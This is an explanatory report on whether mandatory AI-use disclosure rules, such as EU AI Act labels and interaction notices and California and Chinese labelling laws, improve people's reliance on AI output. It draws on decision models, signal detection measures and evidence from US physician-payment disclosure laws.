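# Do Mandatory AI-Use Disclosure Rules Improve Reliance Decisions?

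## What do AI-use disclosure rules require, and of whom?

AI-use disclosure rules are laws, court orders, platform policies and professional standards that require a person or firm to tell others when artificial intelligence produced, or helped produce, something they will read, watch, hear or act on. Most date from 2023 or later, when chatbots and image generators had become ordinary consumer products. Together they now cover customer-service bots, news images, doctors' letters, advertisements, scientific papers and legal briefs. Lawmakers usually justify such rules by saying that people can better judge how much to rely on something if they know AI was involved.

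The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the example of a meteorological institute that posts an AI-written message on its social media profile, warning citizens of stormy weather and advising them on precautions. The European Union's AI Act requires the institute to label the message as AI-generated unless a competent person has reviewed its substance and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. A resident who sees the label then has to decide whether to cancel a journey.

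A resident who acts on the warning without checking it further is relying on it. Doing so when the warning names the wrong district is overreliance. Ignoring a correct warning, or spending an hour confirming it, is underreliance. Defenders of the rule hope for appropriate reliance, in which people accept what is right and reject what is wrong. A label that only made everyone more suspicious would not achieve this, because residents would avoid some bad warnings but also ignore some good ones.

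The European Commission's web page introducing its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* says that disclosure will help people "calibrate their trust and reliance on AI". The guidelines themselves say that one purpose of telling people they are talking to a machine is to avoid overreliance, and cite Recital 132 of the AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles. But the recital, as reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 132* page, mentions only risks of "impersonation or deception". The aim of better reliance is therefore the Commission's interpretation of the recital. It is more ambitious than the aim in the recital's text, because a person can know that a chatbot is a chatbot and still believe too much of what it produces.

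The rules fall into four kinds, according to what the discloser (the person or firm under the duty) has to tell the recipient.

| Kind of rule | Who must disclose | To whom, and when | What the recipient learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction notice | Usually the company that supplies the AI system | The user, by the first exchange | The other party is a machine |
| AI label | The publisher, the AI company or the platform, depending on the law | The reader, viewer or listener, on first exposure | AI generated or altered this item |
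| AI-use declaration | The author, applicant or professional | An editor, registry or court, on submission, and sometimes the eventual reader | AI had a part in the work, and sometimes which part |
| Verification certificate | The professional who signs | The body receiving the work, on filing | An identifiable person vouches for having checked the contents |

### Interaction notices

Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires providers to design AI systems so that people learn they are interacting with AI, unless this would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person (European Commission, *Article 50*, text as amended to 27 July 2026). A provider is, broadly, whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026.

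The European Commission's guidelines are not binding, but they show how it interprets the Act in practice. One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough. A sentence in the terms and conditions, a vague reference to an "assistant", or a banner announcing that services on the site use AI is not sufficient. An AI agent that makes bookings or negotiates contracts must disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. The Commission expects periodic reminders for financial, legal and health advice, and for AI companions to which users may grow attached. It also warns that people stop noticing a message that appears too often, which it calls "banner blindness".

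Those reminders repeat the notice more often where mistakes do the most harm, but they don't change its content. A user who asks about a drug interaction is told several times that the adviser is an AI system, but never how often the system gets drug interactions wrong. The exception for obvious cases also fits poorly with the goal of better reliance. The Commission's examples of systems that need no notice include those intended only for properly trained health professionals, to support diagnosis and suggest treatments. A notice would tell these users nothing new, but they can still accept a wrong diagnosis. Interface's *Contribution to the European Commission's consultation on the draft guidelines* (2026), a submission from a European think tank, made this objection before the Commission settled the text, arguing that neither obviousness nor expertise protects people from persuasive and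 inaccurate output. Interface asked the Commission to acknowledge the limits of disclosure on its own. The sentence about overreliance went into the final version almost word for word.

California has regulated AI disclosure one setting at a time. Its original bot law, SB 1001, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote, but anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable under the law. SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to give clear notice that the companion is artificial wherever a reasonable person might take it for a human. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors at least every three hours.

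California's health-care law, AB 3030, in force since January 2025, covers letters and recorded messages as well as live chats. A clinic or doctor's office that uses generative AI to write messages to patients about their clinical information must include a disclaimer saying so and instructions for reaching a human. The instructions give patients a way to act on the disclosure, which most of these laws do not provide. The requirement does not apply if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message.

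### AI labels

For content, the AI Act places duties on both providers and deployers. Providers of generative systems must put machine-readable marks, such as watermarks or signed metadata, into the text, images, audio and video their systems produce, and must make tools available to detect those marks. Deployers, meaning people or organisations that use AI in a professional capacity, must add a label that humans can perceive without any tool, but only to deepfakes and to text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. A deepfake is an image, recording or video that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful.

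The European Commission counts a scene as a deepfake if its subject could plausibly exist, so a realistic picture of an invented street may qualify, while a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. A video in which a synthetic avatar of a chief executive congratulates the staff on the year's results needs a label. An advertisement showing a real car in front of an AI-generated landscape does not, so long as it does not mislead viewers about the car. In films and satire, the disclosure may be discreet so that it does not spoil the work. The rule for text applies only to published material. It covers an AI-written summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision, but not a consultant's AI-assisted advice to a client on regulatory compliance, although the client is far more likely to act on the advice than the newspaper's readers are to act on the summary.

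Private individuals who make deepfakes for purely personal reasons have no duty to label them, even when they share them on social media. Platforms that only carry other people's content have no duty to label it either, though the Commission encourages them to preserve marks and labels. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, lists prominent marking among the measures very large platforms may use to reduce the risks they create.

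According to the European Commission's Q&A page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the whole article applied from 2 August 2026, except that generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the machine-readable marking requirement. That extension was part of a wider package of amendments, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) identifies as Regulation 2026/1744 of 8 July. Fines run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Nobody has to label deepfakes made before August 2026, so older, unlabelled material will stay in circulation.

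The European Commission announced a voluntary code of practice on 10 June that gives companies a recognised way to show they comply with the marking and labelling duties (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). It comes with an optional EU icon in three variants: one for fully generated content, one for partly modified content, and a basic AI mark to which publishers can add their own words (eWeek, *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels*). The distinction between "generated" and "modified" tells viewers a little more than whether AI was used, but it still concerns how much of the work AI did.

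California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, requires makers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users to embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio that identifies the provider and the system. They must also offer users the option of a visible disclosure and provide a free detection tool. Because the visible disclosure is optional for the user, someone who sees an image may not learn that it is AI-generated unless they run a detection tool. The law doesn't cover text. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved the start date from January to 2 August 2026, the same day as the European rules, and adds duties for large platforms from 2027 and for makers of cameras and other recording devices from 2028.

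New York's law is much narrower. Since June 2026, anyone who produces an advertisement must conspicuously disclose that it contains a "synthetic performer" if they know that it does. A synthetic performer is a computer-generated figure that gives the impression of a human performer but is not recognisable as any real one. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. Ordinary advertising law governs whether claims about the product are true.

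China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, go furthest in scope. They cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, and require both visible labels and hidden ones in the file's metadata. The company whose system generates the content must mark it, the user who posts it must declare it, and the platform must check for marks and add its own notice. If the metadata confirm AI generation, the platform tells the public that the item is AI-generated. If only the uploader has declared it, the platform says that the item may be AI-generated. If there is neither metadata nor a declaration but the platform detects traces of AI generation, it labels the item as suspected. These notices give viewers some indication of how sure the platform is about the item's origin, which European and American labels do not.

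### Declarations and certificates

AI-use disclosure rules apply to the person who puts their name to the work. Since 2023, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, has asked authors to describe how they used AI tools in both the cover letter and the paper. The United States Copyright Office has required applicants since the same year to disclose AI-generated material in a work they register and to explain what the human author contributed. A journal editor may respond to a disclosure by checking the paper's references more closely, whereas the Copyright Office uses it to decide how much of the work copyright can protect, which does not depend on the work's accuracy.

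Some courts require a verification certificate, in which lawyers certify that they have checked the citations in a filing. Where a rule takes this form, the certificate covers the filing's contents whether or not AI helped produce them. This is the only one of the four kinds that directly concerns correctness, but the court still receives only a lawyer's claim to have checked the citations, which can be false.

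The EU's exception to its labelling rule for reviewed text requires a similar check. Someone with relevant knowledge must have reviewed the substance, and the European Commission treats fact-checking as the minimum. Spell-checking, cursory approval and review by another AI system do not count. The exception lapses if AI rewrites the text after the editor has signed off. Someone must also hold legal responsibility for the publication, under a name or function that the public can find. These requirements resemble a certificate, but nobody has to tell the reader that the check took place.

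### Origin and reliability

Most of these rules require the discloser to report how something was made, not whether it is correct. The European Commission's *Recital 134*, the passage of the Act that explains the labels on deepfakes and text, identifies the content's "artificial origin" as what must be disclosed. DLA Piper's *Show your work* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the guidelines, concludes that a mark does not guarantee that content is accurate or lawful. Nor does a missing mark prove that a human made the content, since processing can remove marks and some content never had to carry one. Interface adds that a harmless picture gets the same label as a dangerous one.

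Whether content was made with AI doesn't determine whether it is accurate. The chief executive's avatar may report the year's results correctly, while a photograph made without AI may show a riot in a different city from the one in its caption. Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, makes the same point about political images, which may be generated, edited, staged, taken out of context or misleadingly framed. Of these, only images generated or edited with AI can require an AI label.

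An item's origin sometimes bears on whether it is true. Viewers treat a video of a politician's speech as evidence that the politician gave the speech, and a label showing that AI generated the video removes most of that evidence. The guidelines distinguish authenticity, which concerns an item's source and how it was made, from truthfulness, which concerns whether it is factually correct. The two are often linked in recordings, but much less so in a storm warning or a paragraph of medical advice, because a written claim's credibility does not depend on a camera having been present.

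The European exception for reviewed text also affects what a label means. If publishers labelled only what the law requires, a label on a news summary would indicate that no qualified person had checked it. That would be useful to readers, but only those who knew about the exception could infer it, and even they could not if cautious publishers labelled checked and unchecked text alike. The same applies to California's clinical messages, which need no disclaimer if a licensed provider has reviewed them.

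Elsewhere, the AI Act provides for information about reliability, but for deployers rather than the people who interact with a system. *Transparency Obligations for All AI Systems* (Barata Mir, 2025) quotes the definition of transparency in Recital 27, under which deployers learn "the capabilities and limitations" of a system, people who interact with it learn that it is AI, and people affected by it learn their rights. A hospital that buys a system may therefore know where it tends to fail, while a patient who talks to it knows only that it is AI.

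### What else the rules are for

Improving reliance is one aim among several, and for some of these laws it is hardly an aim at all. When Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, announced the code of practice, she said Europeans "have a right to know" whether AI made or altered what they see, hear or read, eWeek reported. People can have that right whether or not they use the information well. The guidelines list personal autonomy, human dignity, privacy and intellectual property among the interests that transparency serves, along with protection from fraud and deception.

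Disclosure can let people give or withhold consent without helping them evaluate AI output. Article 50(3) of the EU AI Act requires deployers to inform people exposed to systems that infer their emotions or sort them into categories from biometric data such as their faces. If a visitor reads this notice at the door of an exhibition and turns back, the notice has served its purpose, though the visitor has not evaluated any AI output. A patient may likewise prefer to discuss a diagnosis with a person even if the machine is more accurate. Respecting that preference is a matter of dignity, and it may not improve the patient's decisions or may even make them slightly worse.

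Other disclosure rules concern authorship and accountability. New York's rule requires disclosure that a performer is not human, which matters to actors who compete with synthetic performers and to viewers who care whether they are watching a person. A declaration to a journal or a registry records who did what. When AI agents have to reveal their principal, the other party knows whom to hold to a bargain, and when a responsible editor's name is published, a misled reader knows where to complain.

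Disclosure could still serve all of these aims even if it failed to improve reliance. It would serve some of them less well if nobody noticed it, because people cannot consent on the basis of a notice they haven't seen. Accountability depends less on readers noticing the disclosure, since an editor investigating a faulty paper can use the author's declaration years later, even if no reader looked at it.

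## When should knowing that AI was used change a decision?

Knowing that AI produced something helps a reader only if it changes what the reader does, and only if the change is worth the effort. If a label leads someone to check a claim, they may catch an error, or they may spend ten minutes confirming that the claim was right. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how often AI-made items are wrong compared with other items, and on how much harm an error would do compared with the effort of checking.

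### The economic case for disclosure

Economists usually defend mandatory disclosure when one side of a transaction knows more than the other and has different interests. Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014) set out this case in *Disclosure*, a review of the economics and psychology of disclosure laws. A car dealer knows more than the buyer about a car's safety and may care less about it. Buyers can't reward quality they can't see, so sellers have little reason to provide it. In theory, a disclosure law helps buyers choose better, and sellers then improve what buyers can see.

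AI use can fit this pattern. A publisher knows whether AI wrote an article and may save money by using it, while the reader suffers much of the harm if the article is wrong. The fit is looser than with cars, because a crash rating measures safety directly, while AI use is at best a clue to accuracy.

Some economists have argued that disclosure laws are unnecessary. If buyers assumed the worst about anything a seller left out, sellers with something good to report would report it, and buyers would infer that the others had nothing good to say. Readers would likewise assume that an article was machine-made unless it was labeled human-written, so publishers who employ writers would add the label. Loewenstein and colleagues doubt that people reason this way, because people tend not to notice missing information. For example, film studios withhold films from critics when they expect bad reviews,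 and those films initially do better than films that critics saw and panned.

Mandatory disclosure works best when someone can verify it, as a laboratory can check a sandwich's calorie count. Loewenstein and colleagues argue that requiring a disclosure nobody can verify does nothing to close the gap in knowledge between the parties. AI use is easier to verify in some cases than in others. A watermark can confirm that AI made an image, but a court has no comparably direct way to test a lawyer's statement that he wrote a brief without AI.

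The review concludes that disclosure laws often affect the people who make disclosures more than the people who receive them. Most studies of calorie labels found little or no effect on what diners ordered. Yet restaurants in areas with labelling laws added healthier main courses, although the average calorie content of their main courses changed no differently from that at restaurants elsewhere. Appliance makers also responded to energy labels more clearly than shoppers did. Loewenstein and colleagues call this the "telltale heart effect", after the Poe story in which a murderer confesses because he imagines that the police can hear his victim's heart. They describe the evidence as suggestive and suspect that firms overestimate how closely customers read disclosures. They wonder whether the effect will last once firms realise this.

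The European exception for reviewed text could work this way. A publisher who dislikes the label can avoid it by having a competent editor check the article. Readers then get a more accurate article without becoming any better at judging it.

### When checking pays

Suppose an office regularly acts on short reports. Acting on a wrong report costs 1,000 euros. Checking a report costs 30 euros and finds every error. AI wrote a quarter of the reports, and 5% of those are wrong, compared with 1% of the rest.

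A report is worth checking when the probability of an error, multiplied by the loss it would cause, exceeds the cost of checking. Here that means any report with more than a 3% chance of being wrong. Without labels, the staff can't tell the reports apart, so they treat each one as having a 2% chance of error and an expected loss of 20 euros, and they check none. With labels, they know that an AI report carries an expected loss of 50 euros and any other report a loss of 10, so they check only the AI reports.

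| Situation | What the staff check | Average cost per report, in euros |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | Nothing | 2% × 1,000 = 20 |
| Labels on all AI reports | Labelled reports | (25% × 30) + (75% × 10) = 15 |
| Labels on 40% of AI reports | Labelled reports | (10% × 30) + (15% × 50) + (75% × 10) = 18 |
| Labels on all AI reports, but both kinds err at 2% | Labelled reports | (25% × 30) + (75% × 20) = 22.50 |

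Full labelling saves 5 euros per report, and labelling that misses most AI reports saves only 2 euros. If AI and human authors err equally often, the label is worthless, and staff who check because of it waste 10 euros on each labelled report. Because their checks still find errors, they may well conclude that the label is working.

The label is also useful only when an error costs between 600 and 3,000 euros. Below that range, even the AI reports are not worth checking, and above it, all the reports are. If an error costs between 1,500 and 3,000 euros, staff without labels would check everything. Labels show them which reports they can leave unchecked, so a useful label can reduce the total amount of checking.

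Real checks miss some errors. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a mathematical model of workers who hand tasks to AI, treats checks as more or less thorough. A quick look catches obvious errors, but finding the rest may mean redoing the calculation or consulting an expert. If the office's 30-euro check caught only 60% of errors, checking an AI report would save 30 euros on average. That would only cover the cost of the check, so the label would be worth nothing.

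*The Checking Problem* (2026), an analysis of AI in regulated firms, argues that the effort of checking AI output limits the use of AI more than the frequency of errors does. Checking a figure that AI has copied from a form takes much less work than finding the figure, whereas reviewing a judgement can take nearly as much work as making it. An AI label doesn't reduce this work, but traceable citations do, and the instructions for reaching a human that California requires in some clinical messages may too.

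A label also doesn't provide the error rate needed to apply the rule. Readers have to estimate it from experience or from what companies tell them. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models when people should inspect an AI agent's work, warns that optimistic benchmark results can lead users to check less or stop checking. Error rates also change. If better models cut the office's AI errors from 5% to 2%, the label would look the same, and staff who kept checking labelled reports out of habit would be wasting their time.

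A disclosure rule can help more by changing how disclosers behave than by changing how readers do. If the labelling rule led the office's suppliers to review their AI reports and this cut the error rate to 2%, the average cost would fall to 12.50 euros, even if the staff ignored the labels and checked nothing. That is less than the 15 euros when staff use the labels to decide what to check, though it excludes what the suppliers spend on review.

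### Counting good and bad reliance

To judge whether people rely on AI well, researchers need to know whether the advice was right and whether people followed it. This gives four possible outcomes.

| | The person accepts it | The person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **The advice is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and finds that several common measures use only part of this table. The agreement rate is the share of AI advice that people accept, and the switching rate is the share of answers that people change after seeing the advice. Neither measure separates right advice from wrong. If a notice cut agreement from 70% to 60%, people might have accepted less bad advice, less good advice, or less of both.

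People can also accept AI advice by coincidence. A doctor who has already diagnosed pneumonia, and then sees an AI system give the same diagnosis, may not have relied on it. In 20 of the 22 experiments, participants therefore answered alone before they saw the advice, and could then revise their answer. This lets researchers count how often people who were wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who were right resisted bad advice. However, the method is less like ordinary life, because few people write down their own answer before reading a chatbot's.

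Judging each decision by its outcome can also be unfair to people who decided sensibly. In the office example, 95 of every 100 labelled reports that the staff check turn out to be correct, so those checks look needless afterwards, but they were sensible given what the staff knew. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore compare people with an ideally rational decision-maker who has the same information. Among cases where a person's own answer differs from the AI's, the person's reliance level is the share in which they go with the AI, and the appropriate level is the share in which the rational decision-maker would.

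Guo and colleagues then divide the person's losses into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Suppose a person and an AI system disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 60 of them. Someone who follows it on 60 questions chosen at random will be right on only about 52. If the evidence allowed a perfect choice, this person's reliance level would be right, and the entire loss would come from poor discrimination. A general warning about AI might change how often people follow it, but would not show them which 60 answers to accept.

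### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory, a framework for studying decisions made on uncertain evidence, separates these two problems with a pair of numbers. The hit rate (H) is the share of right items that people accept, and the false-alarm rate (FA) is the share of wrong items that they accept. Sensitivity is

d' = z(H) − z(FA)

and response bias is

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)].

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d' of zero means people accept wrong items as readily as right ones, and a higher d' means they distinguish the two better. A positive c indicates a general tendency to reject items, and a negative c indicates a tendency to accept them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives these equal-variance formulas, which assume that the evidence varies equally for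 right and wrong items.

Suppose that readers judge 100 true claims and 100 false ones, first without labels and then with an AI label on every claim.

| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | d' | c | Correct judgements out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without labels | 80 | 40 | 1.09 | −0.29 | 140 |
| With labels | 60 | 20 | 1.09 | +0.29 | 140 |

The label has halved belief in false claims, but readers also reject 20 more true claims and are no better at telling true from false. Testing only false claims would make the label look like a success. For this reason, *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (Höltervennhoff, Schwedes and colleagues, 2025) included true posts with AI-generated images in its experiment.

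Whether the extra suspicion does harm depends on how many of the claims people usually see are true. Correct judgements would fall from 156 to 124 if 180 of the 200 claims were true, but rise from 124 to 156 if 180 were false. It also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake causes. For example, a resident who ignores a true storm warning may lose more than one who cancels a journey because of a false one.

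Some attempts to protect people from misinformation have made them more sceptical of accurate information as well as false. In the online game *Bad News*, players learn how misinformation works by producing it themselves. *Re-examining the bad news game*, by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, reanalysed the experiments on the game and found that in all but two cases it made players more sceptical without making them better at telling true news from false. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. These reduced false beliefs but also made people more sceptical of accurate information.

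More suspicion can be a mistake with AI advice as well. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) combined ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. These averages imply that people were poor at telling right advice from wrong (d' of about 0.4) and had a marked tendency to reject it (c of about 0.6). Yet the AI was right in about six out of ten disagreements, so people would have done better by always adopting its answer. A warning that made them even more reluctant to take advice would probably have lowered their accuracy.

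An AI label can still raise d' across a mixture of labelled and unlabelled items, even if it doesn't help people tell a good AI report from a bad one. With full labelling, the staff in the office example check 62.5% of the wrong reports but only 24% of the right ones. If an unchecked report counts as accepted, their d' is about 1.0. This gain comes entirely from the difference in error rates between AI and human reports. If both kinds erred at 2%, the staff would check a quarter of the wrong reports and a quarter of the right ones, and d' would be zero.

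### Trust, intentions and engagement

Many disclosure studies measure how much people say they trust AI or a labelled item. Trust is an attitude, usually towards a whole system, whereas reliance is something people do case by case. A fall in trust after a disclosure doesn't show that people rely on the system less, let alone that they now reject what they should.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students discuss five two-option questions with an AI assistant. For one group, the assistant argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations, and the students learned the right answer after each one. By then they had good reason to distrust the assistant and pick the option it argued against, but it still persuaded them on 61% of the final questions, which the researchers had chosen because the students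 were unsure of the answers.

Jones and colleagues found that trust ratings broadly tracked behaviour across the groups. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports another experiment, in which people with higher trust scores followed AI advice more often, but the scores explained only about 18% of the variation. People with lower scores made more use of the underlying evidence. Trust ratings can therefore partly indicate how often people follow advice or look into it, but not whether they follow it when it is right.

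People sometimes rely more on a source they trust less. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said that AI systems tend to make things up and are weak at mathematics, yet they relied on them heavily. They trusted human experts more but turned to them less because of the social barriers to asking a person. Reminding such students that a chatbot is only a machine might lower their opinion of it without changing how much they use it.

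Stated intentions have a different weakness, which is that people can say they would verify a labelled article without spending any time verifying it. Loewenstein and colleagues warn that studies of hypothetical choices probably overstate the effects of disclosure, partly because promising a precaution is easier than taking one. Disclosures also stand out more in such studies than in ordinary life, especially when participants compare several items that differ in little else.

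Clicks, viewing times and shares record behaviour, but not whether people rely on what they see. A reader may skip a labelled article because they dislike AI, without doubting its content, or share a labelled picture to mock it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users scrutinise chatbots' answers, notes that chatbot logs record what people write next but little about their beliefs or later decisions. A user who stops asking questions may have accepted the answer or gone to check it elsewhere.

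## What have disclosure mandates in medicine done?

Medicine is a good place to test disclosure laws because hospitals and insurers record what doctors prescribe, whom surgeons operate on, and which patients die. Researchers can therefore see what people did after a disclosure instead of relying on what they said about it. American rules have required disclosure of drug company payments to doctors, death rates after heart surgery, and the risks of treatments and drugs. Patients and doctors usually reacted differently to these disclosures.

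### Did patients use the payment records?

The Physician Payments Sunshine Act, which Congress passed in 2010, requires drug and device companies to report almost every payment or gift worth more than $10 that they give a doctor, from a lunch to a consulting contract. Companies began collecting the data in August 2013, and the government has published them on its Open Payments website since September 2014. Supporters hoped patients would learn what might be influencing their doctors, and doctors would refuse money they didn't want patients to know about.

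About 65% of American patients see a doctor who received industry money in the previous year. *Effect of the public disclosure of industry payments information on patients*, by Kanter, Carpenter and colleagues, surveyed the same 2,180 adults just before a national database of these payments was first released and again two years later. It compared most of the country with Massachusetts, Minnesota and Vermont, which had already made such payments public. Only about 3% of people knew whether their own doctor had taken money, and the release did not change that. In an earlier survey, 1.5% of respondents had used the database.

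The share of people who knew the records existed rose by 9.6 percentage points in the newly covered states relative to the comparison states. But before statistical adjustment, awareness grew by only 3.2 points in the newly covered states. Most of the difference came from a 6.7-point fall in the comparison states, probably because news coverage faded.

Publication may still have affected trust. Kanter, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians*, looked at the 1,388 people in the same survey who had kept the same doctor. On a scale from 5 to 25, their average trust in that doctor had started at 20.5, and it fell by 0.56 points relative to the comparison states, or 2.7%. Since hardly anyone knew whether their doctor had taken money, the fall probably affected doctors who had taken none as well. The researchers suspect news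 stories about the few doctors who received very large sums. (The median doctor on the database received $201 in 2015.)

This looks like a shift in response bias with no gain in sensitivity, although nobody recorded what these patients did. The estimate is also uncertain. Only 144 of the 1,388 people lived in the comparison states, so anything else that changed in those three states could have produced the gap. Among northeastern states alone, the fall was not statistically significant.

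People who look up individual doctors' industry payments rate doctors differently depending on the amount received. *The Effects of Public Disclosure of Industry Payments to Physicians* (Hwong, Sah and Lehmann, 2017) reports a randomised experiment with 278 adults, most of whom looked up doctors on a disclosure website and rated them. Doctors who had received more than $13,000 scored 2.75 for honesty, against 3.36 for doctors who had received nothing. They also scored lower for fidelity, meaning loyalty to the patient's interests, but not for competence. Viewing the website did not change trust in the medical profession. However, participants searched because they were told to, and most were rating strangers, since only 7.9% found their own doctor on the site.

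A later field experiment, also co-authored by the behavioural scientist Sunita Sah, removed the need to search by sending disclosures to patients. *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (Rose, Sah and colleagues, 2021) covered 1,903 patients at a large American academic hospital who had appointments with doctors who had earned more than $20,000 from industry in the past year. Some patients received an appointment-reminder letter that disclosed this, in some cases with an explanation of the risks or benefits of such ties, while others received an ordinary reminder.

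Patients who received the disclosure knew more about their doctors' finances than those who did not, but they were no more likely to miss or cancel the appointment, and they trusted the doctor and the hospital just as much. Unlike the attendance result, the trust result comes only from the 867 people who attended and answered a survey, so it may leave out some who were put off by the disclosure.

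Keeping the appointment may well have been sensible. A payment doesn't show that a doctor's advice is bad, and finding another specialist takes time. The information is more relevant later, when a patient decides whether to question a prescription for an expensive drug made by a company that paid the doctor. The experiment did not measure that decision.

### Did doctors change what they accepted and prescribed?

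Doctors had more reason to pay attention, since the website lists them by name. Pham-Kanter (2014) argued in *Act II of the Sunshine Act* that publication would reduce drug companies' influence only if the public or someone else penalised doctors for accepting money. According to the surveys, patients mostly did not penalise them, but doctors could still respond to the fear of a penalty.

State laws that predate the national one provide evidence that public disclosure reduced some payments to doctors. *Mandatory Disclosure* (Chen, Levonyan and colleagues, 2019) used data that 12 drug companies had released, mostly under legal settlements, covering $316 million in payments to 316,622 doctors between 2009 and 2011. In states that made payments public, doctors who had been receiving less than $100 received less. In places where companies reported only to the authorities, who kept the data confidential,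 payments looked the same as in places with no law. Companies bore the cost of reporting under both kinds of law, so the difference suggests that doctors disliked being seen to take the money.

However, payments above $100 went up. Chen and colleagues explain this with a model in which publicity makes accepting money more embarrassing, so companies have to pay more for the same cooperation. Companies then stop paying doctors who add little to sales and pay the rest more. Disclosure would therefore reduce the number of doctors with industry ties but strengthen the ties that remain. Only three states had public disclosure, and Chen and colleagues could not rule out that other differences between the states explained the results.

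Studies of the national law agree less well:

- Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2021), in *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians*, followed payments by 16 diabetes brands to 50,000 doctors over 29 months. Online publication made no significant difference on average, though payments may have risen for heavy prescribers and expensive drugs. Doctors and companies already knew that publication was coming, so some may have adjusted earlier.
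- Cheng, Duan and Zhou (2024), in *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act*, examined four large companies from 2012 to 2019. In states new to disclosure, the number of doctors accepting meals fell by nearly 900 a year relative to Massachusetts, and by about the same number relative to Minnesota. Travel payments showed no clear change. Each comparison used only 16 yearly observations.
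- *Impact of US industry payment disclosure laws on payments to surgeons* reports the opposite pattern for orthopaedic surgeons, who received more payments after disclosure, mainly food and drink, but of lower median value. Research funding did not change.

Prescriptions matter more to patients than payments do. An early analysis, reported by HealthExec's *AIM* in 2012, found that state laws in Maine and West Virginia made little difference to prescriptions of branded statins (cholesterol drugs) and antidepressants. But these laws kept the payment data confidential, so the result fits Chen and colleagues' finding that confidential reporting has no effect.

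Studies of public disclosure have found declines in brand-name prescribing. *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure* (Chao and Larkin, 2022) compared Massachusetts, which introduced disclosure in 2009, with other states, using 48 months of prescriptions by 5,730 doctors. Brand-name prescribing fell in Massachusetts, mostly among doctors who had prescribed such drugs heavily. UCLA Anderson Review's *Public Disclosure of Drug Company Gifts* reports that the decline was about 4% and that doctors who received the most money showed no significant change.

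*Let the Sunshine In* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2020) compared doctors in counties on either side of the Massachusetts border and also found a decline in the state. The size of the decline is unclear because accounts of the study differ. The publisher's press release, INFORMS's *Are Disclosure Laws Having an Impact on the Physician Pattern of Prescribing* (2020), reports a fall of 46% to 54% for branded statins, but a later paper on the national law cites the study's estimate as 11%.

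The later paper, *Impact of the Affordable Care Act's Physician Payments Sunshine Act* by Li, Wu and colleagues, is the most informative about how the effect arose. It compared 549 doctors in border counties of New York, New Hampshire and Rhode Island, where disclosure was new, with 700 across the border in Massachusetts and Vermont, where disclosure already existed. After companies began recording payments, new prescriptions for branded statins fell by about 7% relative to the comparison group. They fell by about 15% among the third of doctors whose prescriptions had cost the most.

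Most of the decline came before anybody could look up a doctor. Branded prescriptions were already 10.9% lower by August 2014, the month before the first release, and they changed little afterwards. Chao and Larkin found an effect before the first release in Massachusetts as well. Patients cannot have caused these early changes, because the information had not yet reached them. Loewenstein and colleagues described this as the "telltale heart effect". In laboratory experiments, some advisers gave more biased advice after disclosing a conflict of interest, but if that happened here, other responses outweighed it on average.

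Whether patients benefited is less certain. Li and colleagues found no rise in prescriptions for cheaper generic statins to match the fall in branded ones, so some patients may have gone without a statin altogether. Patients still receiving the drugs were no sicker on average than before. They should have been sicker if doctors had stopped prescribing only to those who needed the drugs least. The researchers could not rule out that some patients who would have benefited lost treatment. In Massachusetts, according to INFORMS, generic prescriptions also fell, by 25% to 33% across three classes of drug.

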